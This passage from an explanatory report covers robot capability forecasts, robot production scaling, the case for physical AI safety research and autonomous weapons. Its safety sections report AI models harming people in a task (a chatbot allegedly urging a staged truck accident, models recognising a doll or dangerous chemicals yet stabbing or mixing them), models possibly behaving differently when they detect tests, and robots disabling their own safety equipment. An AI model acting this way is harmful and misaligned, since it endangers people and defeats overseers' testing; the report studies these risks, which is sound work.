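Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that simple hands can do skilled work if they are controlled well, and that AI could eventually provide that control. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s.

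These examples show that much manual work doesn't require fingertips like ours, but not how an AI could learn to control crude hands, since the amputees and operators already had human brains and years of experience with physical objects. The match demonstration fits Binder's view as well as Brooks's, because the woman did light the match in the end. A robot that took 28 seconds could still be useful if it was cheap and worked all night.

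Some recent results also count against Brooks's timetable. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, report that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. The connectors are on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle. CATL claims 99 percent reliability at human speed. If that is accurate and the robots save money, profitable use has already begun, though only for one task in a factory.

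### What robots could do in 2026

Rivière and Denain assessed robots that work without human control and found that they did best where the surroundings were predictable or small errors didn't matter. Driverless trucks haul ore at remote mines, and underwater robots inspect pipes, because a vehicle can usually be 10 centimetres off course without failing. A robot hand reaching for a glass would fail with an error that large.

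| Task | Reported success | Speed and other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving warehouse goods | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human speed or faster, in spaces suited to the robots |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% in a 24-hour run | About 60% of human speed |
| Sorting packages | About 95% in a one-hour demonstration | Four times slower than a worker |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Success falls to 75% on harder items such as jeans |
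| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | Five times slower than a person |
| Tasks from a "Robot Olympics", such as using a key | About 52% on average | No evidence that the robot could use other locks |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | No complete attempt | One robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |

A 95 percent success rate at each step can be too low for a job with many steps. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a robot with that rate will finish only 36 percent of its attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it will finish 98 percent. Robots that notice and correct their mistakes can do better than this calculation suggests.

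Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations involve a robot trained for one task in one setting. One exception is a Physical Intelligence model that folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. For most household jobs, nobody has demonstrated this kind of transfer.

Robots' success rates also drop sharply in simulated tests when conditions are unfamiliar. *X2Real* (2026) tested four general-purpose robot models on tabletop tasks. The overall success rate of one model, wall-oss-preview, fell from 53.9 percent in conditions similar to its training to 34.3 percent in new ones. Success rates were often close to zero when robots had to plug in a charger or use a screw, although they completed some of the steps.

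Simulations don't reproduce real physics perfectly, but real-world tests are slow and usually small. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) says that published tests are often simple and narrow. Small samples also make success rates uncertain. A robot that succeeds in 14 of 15 trials could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 70 to over 99 percent.

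Companies may not need models built for robots to solve these problems. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), general AI models now match or beat specialized robot models on several simulated benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.1 percent on one of them, RoboMME, compared with 60.8 percent for the best entry on the public leaderboard. But the best models succeeded only 17 to 23 percent of the time on three other benchmarks, which cover more varied tasks or require a robot to explore.

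Comparisons between general AI models and specialized robot models can also be uneven. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in 2,100 trials on 42 tasks and compared it with specialized models, but gave extra written information only to the general models. The general models could also be called up to 100 times per trial, which might be too slow or expensive for some jobs.

Rintamaki predicted in *The One Nine Thesis* that robots could reach 90 percent reliability on general manual tasks, at human speed, by the end of 2026. In October, the published results were still far below that.

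### Why robot models use so little computing power

*Compute for Robotic Manipulation*, by the research organization Epoch AI, found that training the largest robot models for handling objects typically took about 1 percent as much computing power as training the largest AI models in other fields. This figure includes the training of any language or vision model that helps control the robot. Training on robot data alone used much less.

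Some companies that make the best robot models also train much larger AI models, so they could presumably use more computing power for robots if it helped. Epoch AI suggests that they can't use it well because of a lack of robot data and limits in the hardware. Language models could learn from text people had already written, but to produce data on physical work, someone usually has to operate a robot, film a person or build a simulation.

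If data became plentiful, companies could use much more computing power to train robot models, and the models might improve quickly. Coefficient Giving thinks this could happen as businesses put more robots to work and simulations get better. Epoch AI left models such as Gemini Robotics out of its survey because it couldn't estimate their training well enough. The survey ended in July 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

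Robotics could also advance faster than forecasts extrapolated from earlier robot models predict. Michael argues in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) that a sufficiently capable general model could control robots itself or greatly improve their training. GPT-6 Astra's score on RoboMME gives this idea some support, but its weakness on more varied tasks suggests that general models hadn't yet sped up robotics in this way.

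### How many robots factories could build

Even a perfect robot design would take time to manufacture. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, made these estimates for 2025:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
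| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this extrapolation very speculative because production started from almost nothing. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, and that demand can't support tens of millions of sales.

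The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. The world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry uses any. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and 2 years or more in most Western countries.

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. They think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Ten million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out robots building robots and any help from superintelligent AI.

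Figures for investment are less precise. Brooks says that investors and technology companies are spending hundreds of millions of dollars, "or perhaps many billions", on training humanoids. Rivière and Denain put the market at about $40 billion for industrial robots and $10 to 15 billion for warehouse robots, but these are estimates of sales, mostly of machines with little autonomy.

### A worked example of robot production

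Cotra and Lee discuss what would follow if robot production doubled every year. If factories made 10,000 robots in year 1, they would make 10,000 × 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> in year *n*, for a total of 10,000 × (2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) since the start. If the robots never wear out, that total is also the number at work. If each robot lasts only a week, the number at work is about one fifty-second of the year's output.

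| Year | Made that year | Made since the start | At work if each lasts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | About 190 |
| 7 | 640,000 | 1.27 million | About 12,000 |
| 14 | 82 million | 164 million | 1.6 million |
| 20 | 5.2 billion | 10.5 billion | 101 million |

Durable robots pass 1 million in year 7 and 100 million in year 14. Robots that last a week reach the same levels in about years 14 and 20. A one-week lifespan reduces the working stock to about a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, but six or seven more doublings make up the difference.

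The 14 years needed to reach 100 million durable robots falls within Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years, so much of his disagreement with Cotra is about when to start counting. The first year has already passed if today's humanoids are good enough to count, but otherwise it may still be decades away.

The example does not consider whether anyone would buy the robots. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour must work around the clock for six weeks to pay for itself. A robot that lasted only one week would lose money, and one that worked four times slower than a person would need to last about six months. Without buyers, production would stop doubling long before year 20, when 5.2 billion robots at $20,000 each would cost about $105 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output.

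A robot that breaks down every week might still be worth having if the repair were cheap. Replacing a worn elbow motor for $500 each week would add only about $3 to the robot's hourly cost, which is why Lee focuses so much on repair. He also points out that a buyer can often choose a simpler machine that does 90 percent of a task and pay a person to bring it a box of parts. A humanoid therefore has to be cheaper than both that combination and a worker alone.

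Robot prices could fall, though people disagree about how far. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that robots might be four times larger than necessary, so shrinking them might reduce their price by a factor of four. He contrasts this with the much faster progress of digital technology. But mass production can also reduce prices. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese companies sell four-legged robots for over 90 percent less than Boston Dynamics, an American competitor.

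The example also assumes that suppliers keep up. Output in year 7 would exceed the 500,000 humanoids that today's supply of reducers allows. But robots that helped build factories and make parts could shorten the doubling time.

### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect robots and automated factories to start building more of themselves after AI has automated most mental work. They divide the growth that follows into three stages.

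At first, AI directs human workers and reorganizes their factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and organizations three times as productive, while office workers moving into manual jobs could double the amount of labour. Together, these gains would multiply physical output by 12, which they round down to a one-time tenfold increase.

Robots then replace the workers, including those who make robots. In the last stage, the machines become microscopic and can multiply much faster.

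Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would initially take to double. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, which suggests a doubling time of about two years if they reinvested all of it in expansion. Better management by AI could reduce this to a year or less. For the second estimate, they assume a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. After allowing for the cost and delay of building new factories, and for cheap AI labour, they again get about a year.

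They expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience and robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three doublings and the first lasts a year, the first three take 3 years, the next three 18 months and the next three 9 months. The number of robots would then grow 512-fold in a little over 5 years.

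As a rough limit, they note that rats can double their numbers in six weeks and fruit flies in days. They call their work a rough research note, and it is not entirely consistent, because one appendix concludes that the initial doubling time is probably "a few years".

Binder reaches a similar result from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that an economy without human workers could double about once a year if it reinvested all its output, or every 20 months if it reinvested half. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Binder suggested one of the methods Davidson and Hadshar used.

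Binder expects a slower start because today's economy has few of the machines that would make robots. He expects overall production to take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. He also expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years, which is more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible over three years.

Lee's doubts still stand, because these calculations assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. But the calculations suggest that growth could be rapid even if people still had to do a few jobs. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people whose jobs had disappeared could do the remaining tasks. An industrial explosion could therefore begin while AI still depended on people, and robots could do most physical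 work long before AI was self-sufficient.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, has claimed that a robot economy could come within months of superintelligence. With present construction methods, a few months would barely be enough to finish the first new factories. A superintelligence might convert existing car plants instead, but such conversions have taken 6 to 10 months in the United States. Davidson and Hadshar say growth could be faster if AI invents advanced nanotechnology early. Kokotajlo's claim therefore depends on how much faster a superintelligence could build than people ever have, and nobody has relevant experience for estimating that.

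### What would change the forecasts

Cotra says she would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robots failed to improve over the next two or three years. She wants to track how many people AI still needs, how good robot hands are, and how many humanoid robots factories make.

Lee would move towards Cotra's view if humanoid robots rapidly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair. This would hold even if their hands remained poor, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. He would be less impressed by growth in specialized robots, because he expects people to go on working alongside them. Cotra would count that growth as progress too.

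Humanoid production is growing quickly enough to fit Cotra's forecast. But as long as most buyers are researchers and marketing departments, the growth is weak evidence that robots can replace workers.

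## The view that widely used robots need a safety field of their own

Robots could become common long before they can do most physical work. In 2025 and 2026, several groups argued that researchers should learn how to make robots' AI safe before robots are widely used, and that research on chatbots won't be enough. They mostly meant civilian robots in places such as homes, warehouses and hospitals.

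### The Physical AI Safety Institute's argument

The most detailed argument comes from the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*. The institute, an American nonprofit launched in 2026, argues that the problem is important, neglected and tractable.

The institute argues that the field matters because an AI with a harmful aim in the physical world usually needs a person to carry it out, and a capable robot would remove that obstacle. It cites a lawsuit over Google's Gemini, which allegedly told a man to go to Miami's airport and stage an accident that would destroy a truck. He went home when the truck didn't arrive. This is a poor example, because the missing truck would have stopped a robot too. The institute concedes that Gemini's behaviour followed a long conversation, and that it knows of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals unprompted.

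The institute worries about robots that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm. It isn't worried about robots that drop plates, since manufacturers must fix that to sell them. Several features of robots could make the problem of unexpected harm worse. Many will run their AI on an onboard computer, where the developer can't easily prevent misuse. They will carry cameras and microphones around people's homes, and people may trust a machine with a body more than they trust a chatbot. More speculatively, the institute suggests that learning through a body could be a route to more general intelligence.

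The institute argues that robot safety is neglected. Companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build robot foundation models and humanoids, but the institute says dedicated funding for their safety "rounds to zero". It acknowledges decades of research on robot safety, but says almost all of it concerns narrow tasks where safety is easy to define, for example as not hitting a worker who enters a factory robot's workspace.

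By "tractable" the institute means only that researchers can easily find useful projects, and it expects the whole problem to be extremely hard. It gives three examples of methods that researchers have already adapted to robots:

- They have identified features inside robot models and adjusted them to change the robot's behaviour, as others had done with language models.
- They have extended reachability analysis, which works out the situations from which a machine can still avoid a failure, to models that learn their own description of the world.
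- They have turned written rules of conduct for chatbots into tests of whether a model recognizes physical danger.

The institute wants to bring more people into the field through a 12-week fellowship, two workshops a year and an online course in 2027. It doesn't plan to run its own laboratory.

### Why safeguards for chatbots may fail on robots

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate programs that check the conversation, but these safeguards mostly check language. A robot foundation model produces movements, and tilting a kettle is the same movement whether a mug or somebody's hand is underneath. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), engineering professor George Pappas similarly contrasts a request for bomb-making instructions, which is dangerous almost anywhere, with pouring hot water, where the danger depends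 on what is in the room.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, add that a safeguard that reads only text can't check whether a movement would exceed the robot's joint limits or hit something. The extra training that turns a language model into a robot model might also weaken what the model had learned about harm. The Physical AI Safety Institute's founders found that some of the original model's concepts survive this training, but they say researchers don't yet understand how those concepts combine with the ability to move. Researchers have already got robots that run on language models to take harmful actions.

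Physical actions are also harder to undo. A programmer can try a risky change on a copy of a database and go back to the original if something goes wrong, but a robot that burns someone's hand can't undo the injury. Even stopping can be dangerous. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and a robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil over a child leaves the child in danger.

In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied robot models that had learned not to perform certain tasks. Some models that wouldn't start a forbidden task still finished it when they took over partway through. Others left it unfinished but dropped what they were holding. The researchers then trained models to hold still at intermediate stages, which cut the rate of finishing forbidden tasks after a takeover to 1.3 percent. This method works only for tasks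 where holding still is a reasonable response, so it wouldn't help with the hot oil.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the research lab Convergent Robotics, point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a large fleet of robots may require someone to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make this faster, but it could give attackers access and threaten people's privacy.

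Safety testing is difficult because researchers can't ethically stage some dangerous situations. Alt and colleagues also expect advanced models to recognize simulations as tests, so the models' behaviour in simulations could be misleading.

A small test can miss a rare fault that matters in a large fleet. Suppose a model of robot makes a dangerous mistake once every million hours of work. A laboratory that ran ten of them around the clock would expect to see the mistake about once every 11 years. If a company sold a million of them and each worked eight hours a day, the mistake would happen about eight times a day.

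### Whether work on language models transfers

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, directly tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse them when they control a robot. They gave seven leading AI models five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or stabbing "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll. The models were general ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without special training for robots. The researchers used little or no trickery and changed only how the model interacted with the world. These are the results for text and for a simulated two-armed robot:

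| What the model had to do | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Give a user step-by-step instructions | 73% |
| Describe its plan, after being told it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write code to move the robot | 25% |
| Look at camera images and choose gripper positions | 19% |
| The same, with a written list of the objects | 18% |
| Look at camera images and choose joint angles | 19% |

The results on a physical robot were similar. Six models that chose gripper positions refused in 18 percent of 612 trials. Three models that chose joint angles refused in 41 percent of 252 trials, compared with 31 percent for the same models in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot.

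Models given a list of the objects refused to put a lithium power bank in water in 68 of 70 attempts when they only had to describe their plan, but they never refused when they controlled the simulated robot's gripper. They had the same list in both cases, so missing information doesn't explain the drop.

The models failed for several reasons, only some of which look like a problem with values. Often a model misidentified an object, for example by mistaking the doll for a bag. Others recognized the objects but didn't work out the consequences. In 21 of 22 trials, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on two household chemicals that people should never mix, but in 18 of those 21 it still tried to mix them. In a few trials, GPT-5.6 Sol recognized the doll and tried to stab it anyway. Better vision might prevent models from misidentifying objects, but it wouldn't prevent a model from stabbing a doll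 it had recognized.

Sun and colleagues used small samples and one wording for each task, and another AI model graded the simulated trials. They acknowledge that stabbing a doll isn't intrinsically violent. More importantly for existential risk, their experiment shows how models respond to dangerous requests from people, not whether a robot would pursue dangerous goals of its own.

Although refusals transferred badly, the method used to train models to refuse seems to work on robots too. *HazardArena* (2026) tested π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on a real robot arm. When the researchers trained it only on safe tasks, it completed those tasks 46 percent of the time and closely matched hazardous ones 39.6 percent of the time. When they added examples of refusal, it did slightly better on the safe tasks and completed the hazardous ones only 0.4 percent of the time. The researchers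 warn that a robot may also fail at a hazardous task through clumsiness, but that can't explain the drop here, because the robot did no worse on the safe tasks.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that locate objects in pictures, as a robot must do before it picks anything up. A model refused 78 percent of one set of harmful requests when it had to answer a question, but only 9.7 percent when it had to locate something. Further training raised both rates above 90 percent, but the trained model still refused requests that would harm property or the robot itself much less often than requests that would harm people.

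These results weaken the claim that robots need an entirely new kind of safety research, but they show that companies can't assume a safe chatbot will control a robot safely. Somebody still has to collect robot examples and train the model on them. Five hazardous tasks are also a tiny sample of what a household might ask a robot to do.

### RAND on hijacked robots

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer and colleagues focus mainly on robots that someone has deliberately turned against their owners. They warn that a single software update could make millions of robots serve an adversary with advanced AI. An attacker who found a flaw shared by many robots could send them all the same malicious instructions, and the robots' AI could carry out the details without further help. The authors call this an insider threat because the robots would already be inside homes, businesses and sensitive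 sites. They leave out robots that governments build for war.

They classify the possible harm by who is responsible and how severe it is:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Threats to leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency that uses robots | General warfare |
| Organized group | Threats to opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
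| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

The table lists only human attackers, but Vermeer and colleagues say that a misaligned AI could also coordinate a large attack. They describe disruption to infrastructure, emergency services and military movements, and point out that recovery would be harder if robots had already replaced the workers who knew how to make repairs. They don't estimate how likely any of this is.

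The warning about a software update applies more to future robots than to most of today's. New software can't add hardware such as hands, and Vermeer and colleagues say that a hacked Roomba could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run advanced AI. Cars and large drones are partial exceptions because they can do serious damage without hands.

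Their plan for managing the risk is a pyramid with three layers. The bottom layer is safe design, so that a malfunctioning robot can move to a place where it won't hurt anyone. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is legal tools, including liability, mandatory standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

Borrowing a principle from cybersecurity, they argue that a robot should have only the abilities its job requires. A floor cleaner doesn't need arms, and a robot that helps elderly people could have a limited grip strength. They also suggest allowing software updates only while a robot is plugged into an authorized charging station. An attacker then couldn't reprogram a whole fleet over the air, though the rule could also delay an urgent repair. To allow quick intervention, they propose an encrypted channel through which authorized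 people could direct a robot away from danger.

Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, general restrictions that would not hurt economic competitiveness. Most of the abilities that make a hijacked robot dangerous also make robots useful. A humanoid that could do only one job, for example, would lose much of its appeal. They therefore recommend rules that vary by setting, from strict bans at sites such as military command centres to light regulation of simple robots in homes. They think the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly. But they want governments to act now, because changing a robot's design is much cheaper before millions of people have bought it.

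### Which harms could reach global scale

Hijacking is only one item in the broader classification by Perlo and colleagues, which has four classes:

| Class | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate harm; accidents | A humanoid puts a full glass on a tilted table, and it falls and breaks |
| Informational | Loss of privacy; misinformation | A home robot repeats its developer's propaganda while it folds laundry |
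| Economic | Lost jobs; inequality; concentration of power | A rich person buys a fleet of humanoids, while others have to rent theirs |
| Social | Bias; unclear responsibility; lack of transparency and trust; unhealthy attachment; wider changes to society | A robotic surgeon removes a healthy organ, and nobody knows who is liable |

Many of these are ordinary problems of product safety, privacy or consumer protection. They can be serious and very common without threatening civilization. Road crashes, for instance, kill more than a million people a year, but they happen separately, so the rest of society can keep functioning. Robot accidents would probably be similar unless a shared fault or a single attacker caused a great many at once.

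Alt and colleagues concentrate on larger risks. They list large-scale, irreversible physical harm, robots that modify or copy themselves, a physical form of gradual disempowerment, and the concentration of economic and political power.

Self-modification is much easier than self-replication. A robot with skilled hands might disable its own safety equipment with ordinary tools, but it would need a whole industrial economy to reproduce without people. Self-replication could eventually have global consequences, but a manufacturer of household robots can do little to reduce that risk by making its robots better at refusing requests.

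Physical gradual disempowerment builds on Kulveit and colleagues' argument about people losing influence. Once machines do most of the work in a warehouse or port, companies redesign it to suit the machines, and people forget how to do the work or even supervise it. Alt and colleagues compare this to cities that planners built around cars and now struggle to change. The process could spread worldwide without an accident because it depends on robots working well, so better safety testing wouldn't prevent it. Governments could, however, require companies to preserve manual controls and train people to use them.

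Robots could also concentrate wealth, because fleets require factories, supply chains and repair networks that few companies can afford. Alt and colleagues warn that automated armed forces could make coups easier, since a leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

The case for a technical field is strongest where one fault, attacker or misaligned AI could affect many capable robots at once. If there were enough robots, the result could be a global catastrophe, though extinction would be much harder to cause. Better security and more reliable ways to stop a fleet would help reduce this risk.

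Alt and colleagues respond to the objection that manufacturers will solve the everyday problems because nobody would buy a dangerous robot. They point out that many workers in Britain in the 1830s lost hands and fingers to factory machinery before regulation caught up. The comparison fits workplaces better than homes, because factory owners chose the machines but workers got hurt. Someone who buys a robot for their own kitchen has a much stronger reason to care whether it is safe.

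### Whether capable AI would solve robotics anyway

If AI learns to do robotics research by itself, it might also work out how to make robots safe, which could make much of today's research obsolete. The Physical AI Safety Institute replies that robots with skilled hands might arrive before then, in which case people would have to make the first generation of capable robots safe without AI's help.

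Alt and colleagues expect AI to acquire different physical abilities over time, as companies train and use it in real settings, and reject the idea that robotics is a single problem that someone will "solve". They think this gradual progress would give people time to influence the kind of robots they get. Perlo and colleagues think advanced AI could speed up the use of robots but also make better safety measures possible, so its overall effect is uncertain.

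General AI models now match or beat specialized robot models on some simulated tests, which weakens part of the institute's argument. The institute says in its white paper that developers don't use language models to control robots directly because they perform poorly, and it treats the different design of robot models as a reason for separate research. If companies start using general models to run robots, the laboratories that make chatbots will also be responsible for the robots' behaviour, and their existing safety teams could do much of the safety work. Those teams would still have to test the models as robot controllers, because Sun and colleagues found the gap in refusals within the same general models.

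Alt and colleagues say they would be less convinced that robots need their own model-level safety methods if AI could develop strong physical skills from text alone. They would still want ways to monitor robots, stop them quickly and specify what counts as safe behaviour in a real room.

### How neglected the problem is

Several of the people who call this field neglected have founded organizations to work in it. The Physical AI Safety Institute asks readers for donations, and Convergent Robotics was looking for collaborators when it published its argument. Bear Häon, who helped found the institute, writes that "almost nobody is working on their safety" in an invitation to submit papers to its first workshop (Häon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026*). These founders may still be right, since people often start an organization because they have noticed a neglected problem, but their figures need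 checking.

The institute's comparison of $18.7 billion with almost nothing exaggerates the gap. The larger figure covers all the money the companies have raised, including more than $1 billion for World Labs, whose technology the institute says has several uses besides robotics. The smaller figure covers only dedicated safety funding, so it could leave out spending on engineers who work on safety inside those companies. One of the speakers Häon lists for the workshop leads work on robot safety and alignment.

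Other institutions fund related research. The American military's research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and Coefficient Giving supported the work that Penn Engineering describes. In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the chip company NVIDIA's safety system for robots and its inspection laboratory, which is meant to help partners prepare for certification. The system covers computing, sensors and software, but the company's description doesn't show how well it would stop a robot from obeying a dangerous request.

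Feng and colleagues trace robot safety from standards for equipment failures to later limits on how hard a robot may press against a person. The field as a whole is not neglected. Researchers have paid much less attention to whether a general-purpose robot makes safe decisions, although they published several experiments on this in 2026. Feng and colleagues also say that the industry still tends to put accuracy and cost ahead of security.

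## The view that autonomous weapons and robot armies are the main danger

Some people think the main danger from robots is their use in war and repression, because an armed robot, unlike a civilian one, doesn't have to malfunction or be hijacked to be dangerous. They make three independent arguments. Cheap autonomous weapons could let a few people kill a great many. Military AI could help start a nuclear war. And a leader with robot soldiers could seize power without needing many people to cooperate.

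### What armed forces already use

Armed forces have used simple autonomous weapons for decades. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) notes that dozens of countries protect their warships with automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and cites a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without a human operator.

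Evidence about autonomous weapons that hunt people is much weaker. In 2021 a United Nations report suggested that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya on its own. The investigators did not show that it had killed anyone, or that no operator had approved its targets. In May 2021 Israel used a swarm of drones in Gaza to find, identify and strike targets. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, there were reports of drones that could in principle work without an operator, but Maas and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether anyone used them that way.

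AI can also help kill a target that a person has chosen. In November 2020, an assassin more than 1,000 miles away shot Iran's top nuclear scientist with a remote-controlled machine gun. AI reportedly adjusted the aim to compensate for a signal delay of more than a second and a half. The gun was not an autonomous weapon, because a person decided whom to shoot.

Outsiders can rarely check how much control a person had over a weapon. On some drones autonomy is a software setting, so a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look the same from the ground as one that doesn't. Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate what their weapons can do, and an army accused of letting a machine kill people has a reason to claim that a person was in control.

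The pressure to make weapons autonomous is easier to see. In 2018, Turchin predicted in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* that better radio jamming would encourage armies to make drones more independent. Both sides in Ukraine have since used drones that, once an operator has chosen a target, fly the last stretch to it without a radio link.

### Cheap weapons and mass killing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because they are scalable. Firing a million rifles takes a million soldiers, plus the people who feed, train and command them. If each weapon finds its own targets, a small group can launch as many as it can afford, so the number of people willing to take part no longer limits how many they can kill.

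This argument is central to the campaign against autonomous weapons. Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* warns that as these weapons spread, large numbers of them are more likely to reach someone who wants to cause havoc. It also says that weapons with facial recognition could pick out people by apparent ethnicity or religious dress, which would make them useful for genocide. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* adds that governments might be quicker to use these weapons than other weapons of mass destruction, because drones, unlike nuclear weapons, could leave the buildings standing in a city the attacker wanted to capture.

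The institute dramatized the danger in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, in which terrorists attack a university with a swarm of small drones. Russell appears at the end to warn viewers that the technology is close. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies military technology, replied in the article "Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'". Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and others answered him. According to Turchin, they argued that countries may have reasons to build large drone armies, that defending against drones isn't easy, and that terrorists could obtain many of them.

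### Whether drones could kill everyone

Turchin asks what it would take for drones to threaten humanity as a whole. He starts with a deliberately oversimplified model in which nobody defends themselves and every drone kills exactly one person. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion, so the attacker needs about 10 billion drones. Small drones cost about $30 each in 2018, which puts the total at $300 billion. Turchin assumes that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, so the price per drone would have to fall to about $10. He thinks mass production could reduce it to nearly $1.

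Defences raise the number of drones needed by less than one might expect. Killing someone in a bunker or on a warship might take hundreds of drones, but only a few million people have that kind of protection, and Turchin estimates that attacking them would take roughly another billion drones. Everyone else could hide at home for only a few days. He also thinks defences tend to cost more than attacks and to arrive later.

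Distance is a bigger obstacle. In 2018 small drones could fly for about ten minutes, or a kilometre or two, so the attacker would have to transport billions of them across all inhabited regions. Turchin estimates that even a billion would weigh about 100,000 tonnes. People on remote islands and in submarines might survive.

Turchin concludes that drones could cause extinction only if several unlikely things happened together. Drones would have to become extremely cheap and travel much farther, and defences would have to fall behind. An arms race or a world war would have to give governments a reason to build enough of them, and someone would have to direct them against all of humanity, perhaps by mistake. Superintelligent AI would also have to arrive late, since otherwise it would probably become the greater danger first. He puts the probability of extinction from drones alone at about 1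 percent, but he gives no calculation and doesn't say what period the estimate covers.

He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes. If they killed nine people in ten, hundreds of millions would still be alive and humanity could survive. But in a world war, drones might attack people who had escaped nuclear strikes and engineered diseases, or finish off a civilization already collapsing.

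Some of Turchin's forecasts were too fast. He thought factories might be able to build tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s, and relied on a projection that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021. Maas and colleagues put actual sales at about 5 million in 2020. If drone production kept growing at the rate Denain and Rivière estimate, factories would have made a total of 10 billion drones by the mid-2040s, though many would have broken by then.

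Maas and colleagues use a much lower threshold than extinction. They define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths, in several regions of the world, within a few years. They still think autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to cause one soon. Terrorists would struggle to prepare an attack that large without anyone noticing, and governments already have other ways to kill a million people.

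The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated the cost of killing people with drones. He assumes that a drone costs $100, that half of the drones fail, and that delivery doubles the price. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million, or $400 per death. Estimates for a single North Korean nuclear warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. At $400 per death, killing a million people would cost $400 million, which many governments could afford. Killing all 8 billion would cost $3.2 trillion, more than the world's military spending in 2024.

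Maas and colleagues also doubted that manufacturers could supply enough drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that armies would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made this forecast badly out of date, since Ukrainian officials say their country makes millions of drones a year. Those drones haven't killed millions of people, because many miss, lose their signal or attack vehicles. One death per drone is therefore a very pessimistic assumption for a war in which both sides defend themselves, though it may be less pessimistic for an attack on unprotected civilians.

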